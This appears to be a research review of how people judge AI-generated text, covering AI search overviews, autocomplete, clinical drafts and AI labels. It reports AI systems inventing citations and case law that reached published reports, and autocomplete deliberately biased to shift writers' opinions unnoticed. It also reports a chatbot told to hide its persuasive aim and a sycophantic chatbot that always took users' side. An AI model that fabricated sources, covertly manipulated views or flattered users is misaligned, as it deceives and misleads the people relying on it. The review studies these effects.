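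Paper alone probably has a small effect on belief in AI-written text, since it now seems to have little effect on belief in human-written text. Nobody can yet infer how a complete formal document affects belief. An official letter combines paper with a public body's name, and its reader may have a lot to lose by ignoring it. The reader also can't ask a follow-up question or open a link, and printing may remove any AI label shown on the original screen. Some of these differences could increase belief while others reduce it, and adding up the results of separate experiments would not show the overall effect.

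### Text that passes through several AI systems

Formal documents also tend to be worded differently from chat, and wording can affect credibility in any channel. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, a small experiment, readers found an author more credible when the text was easy than when it was difficult (4.33 against 3.49), but only when the text agreed with what they already believed.

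A report may now contain text that one AI system summarised and another rewrote. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested how such a process affects a text. They told Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a text to another AI system, gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this 100 times. Finally, they asked for a version for a human reader.

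One experiment started with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, they initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. The model made the hedged texts more assertive and the assertive ones less so, and all ten ended close to 4.4.

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people to read a hedged text and an assertive one, either both in their original versions or both after the 100 steps. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the rewritten version of each text as more credible.

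| Rating | Hedged text, original | Hedged text, rewritten | Assertive text, original | Assertive text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| I would share this | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

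The increases in the first three rows range from about 0.5 to 1.2 points. Wording caused them, not the channel, because everyone answered the same kind of survey and only the text differed.

Greater assertiveness cannot be the whole explanation, because the assertive text gained credibility even though it became less assertive. Readers may just have preferred normal prose, since both originals were strangely written. The hedged one called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the assertive one called its claims "irrefutable fact". The content also changed. The original hedged text mentioned only "scattered observations", but the rewritten version opened with "Recent research suggests" and said that people typically make up the saved calories later in the day.

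That change of content also helps to explain why readers were no more willing to use sweeteners. The rewritten hedged text said that sweeteners may work less well than people hope, so readers who believed it had less reason to try them. The rewritten assertive text made a much milder claim than the original. The result therefore does not rule out that credibility influences behaviour. Readers did become more willing to share both texts, which is also an intended behaviour.

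A second experiment shows how this process can create errors. Ghafouri and Ferrara began with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. In the article, a councillor who opposed the plan pointed out that an earlier parks project had gone 40% over budget. In the rewritten version that people read, the library project itself faced potential overruns of up to 40%. This version no longer named the councillor, so one opponent's argument appeared to be a finding about the project.

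Readers of this version answered four factual questions with 42% accuracy, compared with 81% for readers of the original. Much of that drop was unavoidable because the shorter text left out some of the answers. Readers partly noticed the loss and were less likely to say they had enough information to form an opinion.

Report-like structure did not always make a text seem better. The model turned a balanced discussion of data privacy into a numbered list of three trade-offs. Readers rated the list as presenting different perspectives less fairly (4.85 against 5.90) and felt they understood the issue less well.

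A real document would rarely pass through 100 AI systems, but most of the information loss in the library experiment happened within the first 20 steps, and half of the hedged phrases were gone after the first. An office that asks a model to summarise a summary could lose the same kind of detail. But the experiments used only one model, and readers saw only one rewritten version of each text.

### Errors that reached print

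In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by a law professor whose work Rudge knew. The title seemed to be outside the professor's field, and the book did not exist. The report also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

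Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. The department had relied on Deloitte to check the report, and neither caught the false references before publication. But this does not show whether anyone in the department believed those references, or even read them. Officials may have accepted the recommendations because they trusted Deloitte, or because they already agreed.

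On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that it later said its newsroom had neither created nor approved. The supplement recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist, though most of the authors were real. A freelance writer for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, had used AI to produce the list and had not checked it. The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried the supplement.

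Readers who knew the authors' work exposed the errors on social media within two days. The newspaper had relied on King Features, which had relied on the writer, so the page ran under the Sun-Times name without any of the newspaper's editors having checked it. It is unknown how many subscribers believed the list. The quick discovery does not show that readers were generally sceptical, since a few alert readers can expose a mistake that thousands of others accept.

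In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit, false content went from a chat window into a formal document. A lawyer for a passenger suing the airline asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and in March 2023 his firm filed a brief that cited several invented ones. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. The judge later fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The lawyer had believed the cases when he read them in a chat, but the airline's lawyers doubted them when they read the court filing. They were paid to find weaknesses in the brief, and looking up the cases it cited was part of their job, so their doubts don't show that people are more sceptical of documents.

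## Answers and suggestions built into search, writing and clinical software

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* had to open ChatGPT, ask for cases and copy its reply into the brief. An embedded tool removes those steps because it is an AI function inside software that people already use for another purpose, such as a search page, a word processor or a patient record. Its output appears where people expect search results or their own words, so they may not notice that it comes from a separate source.

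People can receive AI-generated text from search engines and word processors without asking an AI system for anything. A woman whose housing benefit claim has failed might search Google for "housing benefit review deadline" and read "one month" in a box above the links. The caseworker answering her complaint might type "You have" and accept the word processor's suggestion, "one month from the date of the decision".

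People might believe AI-generated text built into software because they trust the software, or because it never occurs to them to check the text. A large experiment suggests that looking like an ordinary search result adds very little trust. Experiments with writing software show a clearer influence, but on opinions rather than on belief in facts. Studies of clinicians show that wrong AI advice can do great damage, but provide much less evidence on whether it matters where the advice appears.

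### One text as an AI answer and as a search result

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine search queries. Five queries concerned political disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four concerned inflation, jobs lost to AI, adult vaccines and climate change. The text came from Google's AI summaries, now called AI Overviews. One group of 814 saw it as an AI answer and knew AI had written it. Another 842 saw the same words laid out as a featured snippet, the box in which Google quotes a web page, and the researchers told them that generative AI had not written it.

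Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7, which measures message credibility despite its name.

The score was 0.04 points higher for the search result. This gap was barely statistically significant in an ordinary test and not significant in a stricter one. The ordinary test treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine, and someone who trusts one answer tends to trust the next. For the stricter test, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, and 27% of the reshuffles produced a gap that large. Their conclusion that people trust AI search less on average is therefore doubtful. The evidence on sharing is stronger. People were 0.14 points more willing to share the search result with a friend, and this difference remained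 significant in the stricter test (p = 0.024).

By the stricter test, the true gap in trust is unlikely to exceed about 0.12 points, roughly half the gap Gaiser and Utz found between reading and hearing. This is evidence against the idea that people believe whatever looks like an ordinary search result.

The experiment does not settle whether embedding matters. The layout and the statement about AI changed together, so their separate effects are unknown and could have cancelled out. Both versions also looked like part of a Google page, which may have led participants to trust both. Most importantly, the researchers told all participants whether AI had written the text, whereas people using a real search page may not notice.

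Two of the answers in Li and Aral's study contained mistakes, although the study did not deliberately vary correctness. The answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. The answer about vaccines misstated the age range in the article it cited. Inflation was also the topic on which people trusted the AI version reliably less than the search result. This would be consistent with the familiar search layout making people less likely to suspect an error, but it is only one topic out of nine, and trust in the vaccine answer did not reliably differ between the two versions.

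### Reference links and other cues

Another 785 participants saw the AI answers with clickable reference links. The links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12, and both increases remained statistically significant under the stricter test. For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with the bad link, a difference that chance could explain, and the true loss is probably below 0.05.

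So the links worked as authority cues. People trusted an answer more because it had references, whether or not the references were any good. Few participants can have checked them, because those who saw links made only about one more click for every three answers than those who did not, even if every extra click opened a link. Someone who did open a link might also have picked one that worked.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of AI systems with web access in which even a top system's cited sources did not support roughly 30% of individual claims. Links that unreliable are a poor reason to trust an answer, though systems may have improved since then. The GOV.UK designers also found that users took links as a mark of credibility, so an organisation that adds links to its AI answers should expect users to believe the answers more, whether or not the links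 support the text.

Invented popularity figures had a larger effect. Li and Aral added a line to some answers stating what percentage of users had found such information helpful, and chose the number at random. Answers with a figure between 5% and 35% scored 0.21 points lower than those with a figure between 65% and 95%. Hoq and colleagues found no reliable effect of likes and shares on belief in headlines, perhaps because people can like an item without finding it accurate or useful. A paragraph explaining how Google's AI search works and describing its advantages and limitations made no difference to trust on average.

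In some answers, Li and Aral highlighted statements in green if a valid reference supported them and in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. In the paper's most misleading summary, they conclude that showing the system's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low.

Their figures support a narrower conclusion. Nobody saw green highlighting alone. Some answers had both colours and others only orange, and the orange-only answers scored 0.34 points lower. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the separate effects were roughly:

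both colours = −0.16 + 0.34 ÷ 2 = +0.01

orange only = −0.16 − 0.34 ÷ 2 = −0.33

Nearly all of the loss therefore came from answers in which only the doubtful statements stood out. Readers can reasonably trust an answer less after learning that other sources contradict part of it, so the result is not a strong argument against such marks.

### How often people see AI answers in search

Li and Aral ran their experiment in March and April 2024, when AI answers were still new to search. To measure growth since then, Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, 42% of the queries produced an AI answer in 2024 and 67% did in 2025. Because the queries were identical, the increase came from Google's decisions or technology, not from changes in what people searched for. The number of countries with AI answers rose from 7 to 229.

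The change was greatest for queries about Covid, which almost never produced an AI answer in 2024 but did so 66% of the time in 2025. Only half of those answers had references, compared with 92% of the answers to other queries. People who judge an answer by its links would have had less reason to trust the Covid answers, although a missing link is easy to overlook.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the everyday searches of American volunteers in January and February 2026 and found AI Overviews on about 42%, compared with 67% of the test queries. They attribute the difference to the kinds of query. About two-thirds of the test queries were questions, which are much more likely to produce an AI answer than a search for a website by name.

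### Why fewer clicks do not show more belief

Agarwal and Sen also ran a field experiment in which volunteers installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's pages and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw the pages as usual.

When a search triggered an overview, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search if they could see the overview and 0.61 times if the extension had removed it. The overview cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Clicks fell only when the overview was at the top of the page, but Google chose the position, so the searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways.

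Some people probably stopped clicking because they believed the overview, but the drop in clicks doesn't show how many. A person can doubt a summary and decide that the question isn't worth more time, while someone who believes it may click to learn more. Even without an overview, more than half of the searches ended without a click to an outside site.

The survey results don't suggest greater belief either. After two weeks, people with and without overviews reported the same trust in AI-generated information and the same satisfaction with Google. Overviews didn't reduce clicks reliably more among people who had trusted AI information at the start, but they did among people who were comfortable using AI tools, which fits convenience at least as well as belief. The survey measured general trust, though, so it could have missed greater belief in the particular answers people read.

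Fewer clicks mean fewer chances to discover a mistake. If the claimant reads "one month" in the overview and stops there, she won't see the benefit office's page, which gives the limit as fourteen days. Aral and colleagues cite more direct evidence of reliance from two randomised experiments. People who used AI search tools finished in half the time and were about as accurate as people using ordinary search when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

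The field experiment also suggests that people pay little attention to AI embedded in a familiar page but do notice a new interface. Over 95% of the participants whose overviews had disappeared either noticed no change in their search pages or were unsure. In a third group, whom the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search, many left the study or found ways around the redirection, and those who stayed were less satisfied.

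### Suggestions that arrive while people write

People reading AI text in search can see that they did not write it, whereas an autocomplete tool offers to finish a writer's own first-person sentence, and the writer can accept the suggestion with one key. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes a person who wrote a film review while a tool suggested mostly negative phrases. The writer said afterwards that they had not thought the system was biased, but believed that it "knew [the movie] was bad". Writers whose opinion differed from the suggestions were more likely to notice the slant.

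Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published the main experiments on AI writing suggestions in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, gives the fullest account. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from a language model that the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions.

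On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote without help. The fixed list had less effect, according to Cornell University's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026).

That comparison comes closest to testing the effect of embedding itself, because both groups saw arguments from the same model for the same side. It suggests that arguments persuade people more when they appear while people are writing than when people read them beforehand. But the content was not identical, because the tool fitted its suggestions to what the person had just typed and could repeat a point in several forms. A list is also easy to skim and forget. The extra influence could come from the tailoring, the repetition or the timing, as well as from people mistaking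 the suggestions for their own thoughts.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. The suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on the other two topics. People who wrote with the tool again moved towards its position, while those who wrote without it did not. The influence was therefore not limited to one topic or political direction.

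Warning some participants before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, that the tool was biased made no detectable difference. Both groups' views shifted about as much as those of people who got no warning. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation in other studies. But the experiment could have missed a small benefit, because its 1,097 participants were divided among a control group and at least three versions of the procedure, with fewer than 300 people per group on average. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each suggestion to work.

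Most participants did not notice the bias. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Naaman's group found the same in an earlier version of the study. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," Naaman said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

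Williams-Ceci lists several possible reasons for the shift. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, they may infer their opinion from it, or the suggestions may just bring one side's arguments to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) adds that people rework a suggestion in their own tone and with their own experiences, so the AI's framing remains in what feels like their own reasoning. That study did not test causes, and Williams-Ceci's experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

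One result seems to support the idea that seeing the arguments is enough to shift attitudes. In the first experiment, about 30% of the people offered suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. But they may still have written along the lines the tool proposed. They were also self-selected, so comparing them with everyone who wrote without help is less reliable than comparing the full groups.

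These experiments are strong evidence that embedded suggestions can change opinions, at least for a short time. They are weaker evidence about errors, because the essay questions had no correct answer. Opinions can still rest on factual claims. Science News quotes a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, a disputed legal claim worded as settled. The experiments did not measure whether people came to believe such statements. The researchers also biased the tools on purpose, and participants may have cared less about the essay than they would about a letter of their own. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), on a related experiment, makes the same point about paid online workers, who have less reason to check that the suggestions they accept express what they mean.

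### Approving text under one's own name

People also seem content to present AI text as their own without changing it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited the AI version only 23% of the time, usually changing a few words, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than what they had written.

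Readers who did not know which paragraphs were the AI versions rated the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in those versions, on scales from 0 to 100. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but pop-up notices about this tendency did not lead a second sample to edit more or choose the AI version less often.

Embedding can therefore affect two people's judgements. The caseworker may accept "one month" without checking it, and the claimant then reads it as the caseworker's own statement. In a further study, Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and considered their writing more persuasive, when the AI had distorted it more. The experiment did not use an autocomplete tool. Its writers also composed their own paragraph before seeing the AI's, whereas people who start from a suggestion have no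 paragraph of their own to compare it with.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Following an embedded error could do the most harm in clinical software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest figures on this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

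| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate them. They overstate the harm compared with working without AI, because the figures in the middle column include the benefit of a correct suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated study, does compare against working without AI. It reports that, among 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved diagnostic decisions, while wrong advice made them worse than decisions without AI.

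Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when a current model gave them wrong answers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, more advanced training appeared to strongly protect radiology residents from this bias. The size of that protection is very uncertain because the study had only 20 residents, and the mammography experiment shows that experience alone is not enough to prevent the bias.

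Clinicians can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

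How the advice arrived may explain part of the contrast. The radiologists had a specific suggestion for every image, whereas the physicians had to decide when to consult the model, what to ask and how to use a long reply. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI suggestions that appeared while physicians were still questioning the patient, and reported a sign of over-reliance. In its discussion, the paper argues that the value of such advice may depend on how it fits into physicians' reasoning as well as on the model's ability. But classifying an image and working out a diagnosis are different tasks, so comparing these studies gives only a clue about the effect of embedding advice in software.

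### Drafts inside the patient record

The best-documented tools built into health records draft replies to patients' messages. Each draft appears in the clinician's inbox, where the clinician can edit it, send it or start again. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. The live trials mainly used software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

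Building AI text into software evidently does not make people accept all of it. Clinicians treat drafts very differently from the writers who left 77% of AI paragraphs untouched. They are responsible for what they send, know things about the patient that the draft omits, and often find the drafts too long. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes an example in which a 103-word draft became a 59-word reply.

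Frequent editing does not prove that clinicians catch errors. In another example from the same study, the physician left the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. Editing this way improves the message but could leave a false sentence in the part that already reads well. Measuring how often errors survive would require giving clinicians drafts with known errors and counting how many remain in the messages they send. The 103-word draft already ended, before the physician rewrote it, with a notice that a named person had reviewed and edited it. If a clinician sent such a draft without reading it, the notice would be false.

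*For the record*, a review of tools that use AI to write consultation notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with memory, but a caseworker who accepts a deadline suggested by a word processor may have nothing to compare it with.

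### Separating placement from time pressure and advice

Clinicians often use embedded tools in a hurry, so a high rate of accepted errors could come from the wrong advice itself, its place in the software or the lack of time. An experiment can separate these causes by varying each one while holding the others constant. The invented figures below show the share of clinicians who make a particular mistake.

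| Condition | Enough time | Short of time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong advice in a separate window | 20% | 30% |
| The same advice inside the record | 25% | 50% |

When clinicians have enough time, the advice itself adds 10 points to the error rate, and placing it inside the record adds another 5. Time pressure adds 5 points even without AI. When clinicians are short of time, moving the advice into the record adds 20 points, so in this example embedding does most of its harm under time pressure. Someone who compared hurried clinicians who get the advice in the record with unhurried clinicians who get it from a separate chatbot would find a gap of 30 points and might wrongly attribute all of it to embedding.

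The clinical figures above come from comparisons of right advice with wrong advice, or of advice with no advice. They show that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but they do not isolate the effects of placement or time pressure. Those effects would be hard to measure in a small experiment, because detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, for example, with 80% probability takes about 1,100 independent decisions in each group, and more if each clinician makes several.

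People can leave good advice unused even without time pressure. The physicians in the diagnostic trial had an hour for up to six cases and spent about nine minutes on each, with or without the language model.

Embedding AI output in existing software could reduce errors by putting it near the information needed to check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. A draft inside the patient record appears next to the test results and earlier letters that could expose a mistake, while a clinician using a separate chatbot has to go back and find them. An AI Overview appears directly above links to other pages. This proximity helps only if people look, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an overview at the top of the page made them less likely to open the pages below it.

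## What an AI label does to belief

Without a label, people may mistake an AI-written sentence for a colleague's own words or an ordinary search result. The argument for disclosure assumes that they will correct their beliefs once a label identifies the text as AI-written. Researchers have tested labels many times, usually by adding them to otherwise identical text, but their results seem to conflict because they measured different things.

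Suppose the letter about the housing benefit decision ends with the words "Written with the help of AI". The claimant may think less of the caseworker who signed it (a loss of trust in the author), and she may doubt the sentence about one month (a loss of message credibility). If the letter also argues that a review is not worth requesting, she may be harder to persuade. She could react in all these ways without gaining discernment, which is the ability to tell a correct letter from a wrong one.

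AI labels often lower trust in authors. They slightly lower the credibility of some messages and barely change persuasion. There is little evidence that they improve discernment.

### Trust in the author

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that disclosing AI use reduced trust every time (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as a note that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, did not prevent the drop.

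In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), two researchers attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. They argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks less legitimate once its author draws attention to AI.

Schilke and Reimann tested this explanation in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), where 94 people read a notice in which a company director dismissed a warehouse worker. Participants who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than those who saw no mention of AI (2.38 against 2.81, d = 0.46). They also found his way of working less typical, and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first find the use of AI unusual, which leads them to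 question the person's commitment and authenticity and then to trust the person less.

A replication with a sample of 94 found the same pattern, but the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.9. The proposed sequence is also uncertain because it rests on correlations between ratings that each person gave in one sitting. People may object to AI more in a dismissal notice than in a letter about a deadline.

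Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested how the penalty varies with the kind of text. They had 261 people in Japan read texts such as an encyclopedia entry, a political speech and a letter to a friend in hospital, and rate each author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100 percent of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. AI had in fact written all the texts.

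Trust in the author fell, and it fell further when the stated percentage was higher. In the statistical model, the baseline drop per question on a seven-point scale was about 0.8 points for factual descriptions and about 1.1 points for personal messages. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Participants answered the same questions twice, with news about AI in between, which may have encouraged them to change their answers, so the drops could be larger than in ordinary reading.

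Some participants' reasons concerned accuracy. In 144 of 929 comments, they doubted the author's credibility or expertise, most often for descriptive and analytical texts. One participant found it "unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". That worry is reasonable and would apply equally to a caseworker who accepts a suggested deadline. Others called the author lazy or the message insincere, which has no bearing on whether the deadline is right.

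### Credibility of the message

Readers can think less of an author and still accept what the text says. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated short human-written texts: news, health articles, travel descriptions or jokes. Each person saw one text credited to a named writer, one credited to a named writer "with AI assistance" and one described as AI-generated. They rated the creator's qualifications at 3.34 out of 5 for the writer alone, 3.26 for the writer with AI and 3.23 for AI. The labels did not reliably change how trustworthy participants found the content.

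*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of research, describes a similar result for advice. People who learned that AI had written the advice thought the source was less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that an AI label lowered an article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. They showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. Because the participants came from a random sample of addresses, this result is more likely to hold for the general public than results from volunteers on survey websites.

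The loss may be smaller now. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when more than half of the participants asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label had less effect on participants who first read a short explanation of the technology. The published estimates imply a drop of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. If unfamiliarity caused much of the loss, the loss should have shrunk as people got used to AI.

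The label did not detectably change support for basic income. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's views on such a policy are too settled for one label to affect. Participants did not rate their support before reading, so the experiment does not show whether the article persuaded anyone.

### Persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

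The messages moved people by 9.7 points on average on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label made almost no difference (0.1 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.8). Messages labeled as AI-generated moved people 1.0 point less than messages labeled as human-written, a gap that chance could explain. The labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate people found the messages or whether they would share them.

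Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief in them does not explain the result. But the AI label described the model as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people had firm views, so the experiment provides little evidence about persuasion by false claims.

Labeling a chatbot has had equally little effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They ran the experiment in July 2026, just before European rules began requiring that people be told when they are talking to AI. One group saw no label, and another saw a notice before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions to argue for a particular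 position and hide that it was trying to persuade.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 when people also saw the instructions. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. But 98 to 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label.

People did learn something new from the instructions, and seeing them roughly halved the chatbot's influence. It also made people think worse of the campaign, which the AI label alone did not. The experiment can't show which part of the instructions mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose might put people off more than learning which side it is on. The experiment also didn't test whether people became better at rejecting false arguments or just resisted all arguments.

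Warning people about a chatbot's faults does not always reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered participants' trust in it (d between 0.11 and 0.18), but did not reliably change how right they thought they had been or whether they meant to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because the estimates for how right people felt are consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.2.

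### How trust can fall while persuasion holds

These results are compatible because trust in an author and persuasion by a message depend on different things. A caseworker's effort and sincerity matter a great deal in an apology, but an argument for paying student athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it. The largest drops in trust came in experiments about people who had given AI work that others expected them to do themselves, which is not the situation when the source is a chatbot.

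A small loss of credibility might also reduce persuasion by too little to detect. Wang's label lowered perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale. If the message also lost 4% of its persuasive effect, the 9.7-point shift in Gallegos's experiment would shrink by 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, and detecting one of 0.4 points would take more than 50 times as many people.

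Some contrary findings come from asking people how persuasive a message is instead of measuring whether it persuades them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI than when the same arguments were labeled as coming from a human, especially an expert. The lower ratings may reflect what people thought of the author. Gallegos and colleagues point out that earlier research found that ratings of a political message's quality do not necessarily match its effect on opinions.

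### True and false content

A label could reduce belief and still leave people no better at recognising errors. In the invented example below, a benefit office publishes 100 AI-written statements, of which 90 are true. Without a label, readers believe 80% of the true statements and 50% of the false ones. The label lowers both figures by 10 percentage points.

| | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
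| Belief in true statements | 80% | 70% |
| Belief in false statements | 50% | 40% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 30 points |
| True statements that a reader doubts | 18 | 27 |
| False statements that a reader believes | 5 | 4 |

Discernment stays at 30 points. The label prevents one false belief but makes the reader doubt nine more true statements, so it is worthwhile only if believing a false statement does more than nine times as much harm as doubting a true one. This might be true if the false statement is about a deadline and a doubtful reader just phones the office to check. If half of the statements were false, the same label would prevent five false beliefs and create five needless doubts.

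An "AI-generated" label cannot by itself show which of the office's statements are wrong, because it appears on all of them. It can help people tell the true ones from the false ones only by prompting them to look more closely. Labels could be more informative in a feed that mixes human and AI posts, if the AI posts were more often false.

Experiments that used both true and false content give little reason to expect that AI labels help people tell them apart. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes an experiment in which AI labels lowered trust even in true headlines. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole text.

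The Debrief reports an experiment in which 433 people rated social media posts about health, with or without a notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made accurate posts less credible and often made false posts more credible. This is the opposite of what a label should do, but the experiment used only eight posts, too few to show that the same would happen with health information in general.

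One possible explanation is that the notice made people pay less attention to each post and more to what they thought of AI in general. Their belief would then be a mixture:

belief = (1 − w) × judgement of the content + w × general opinion of AI content

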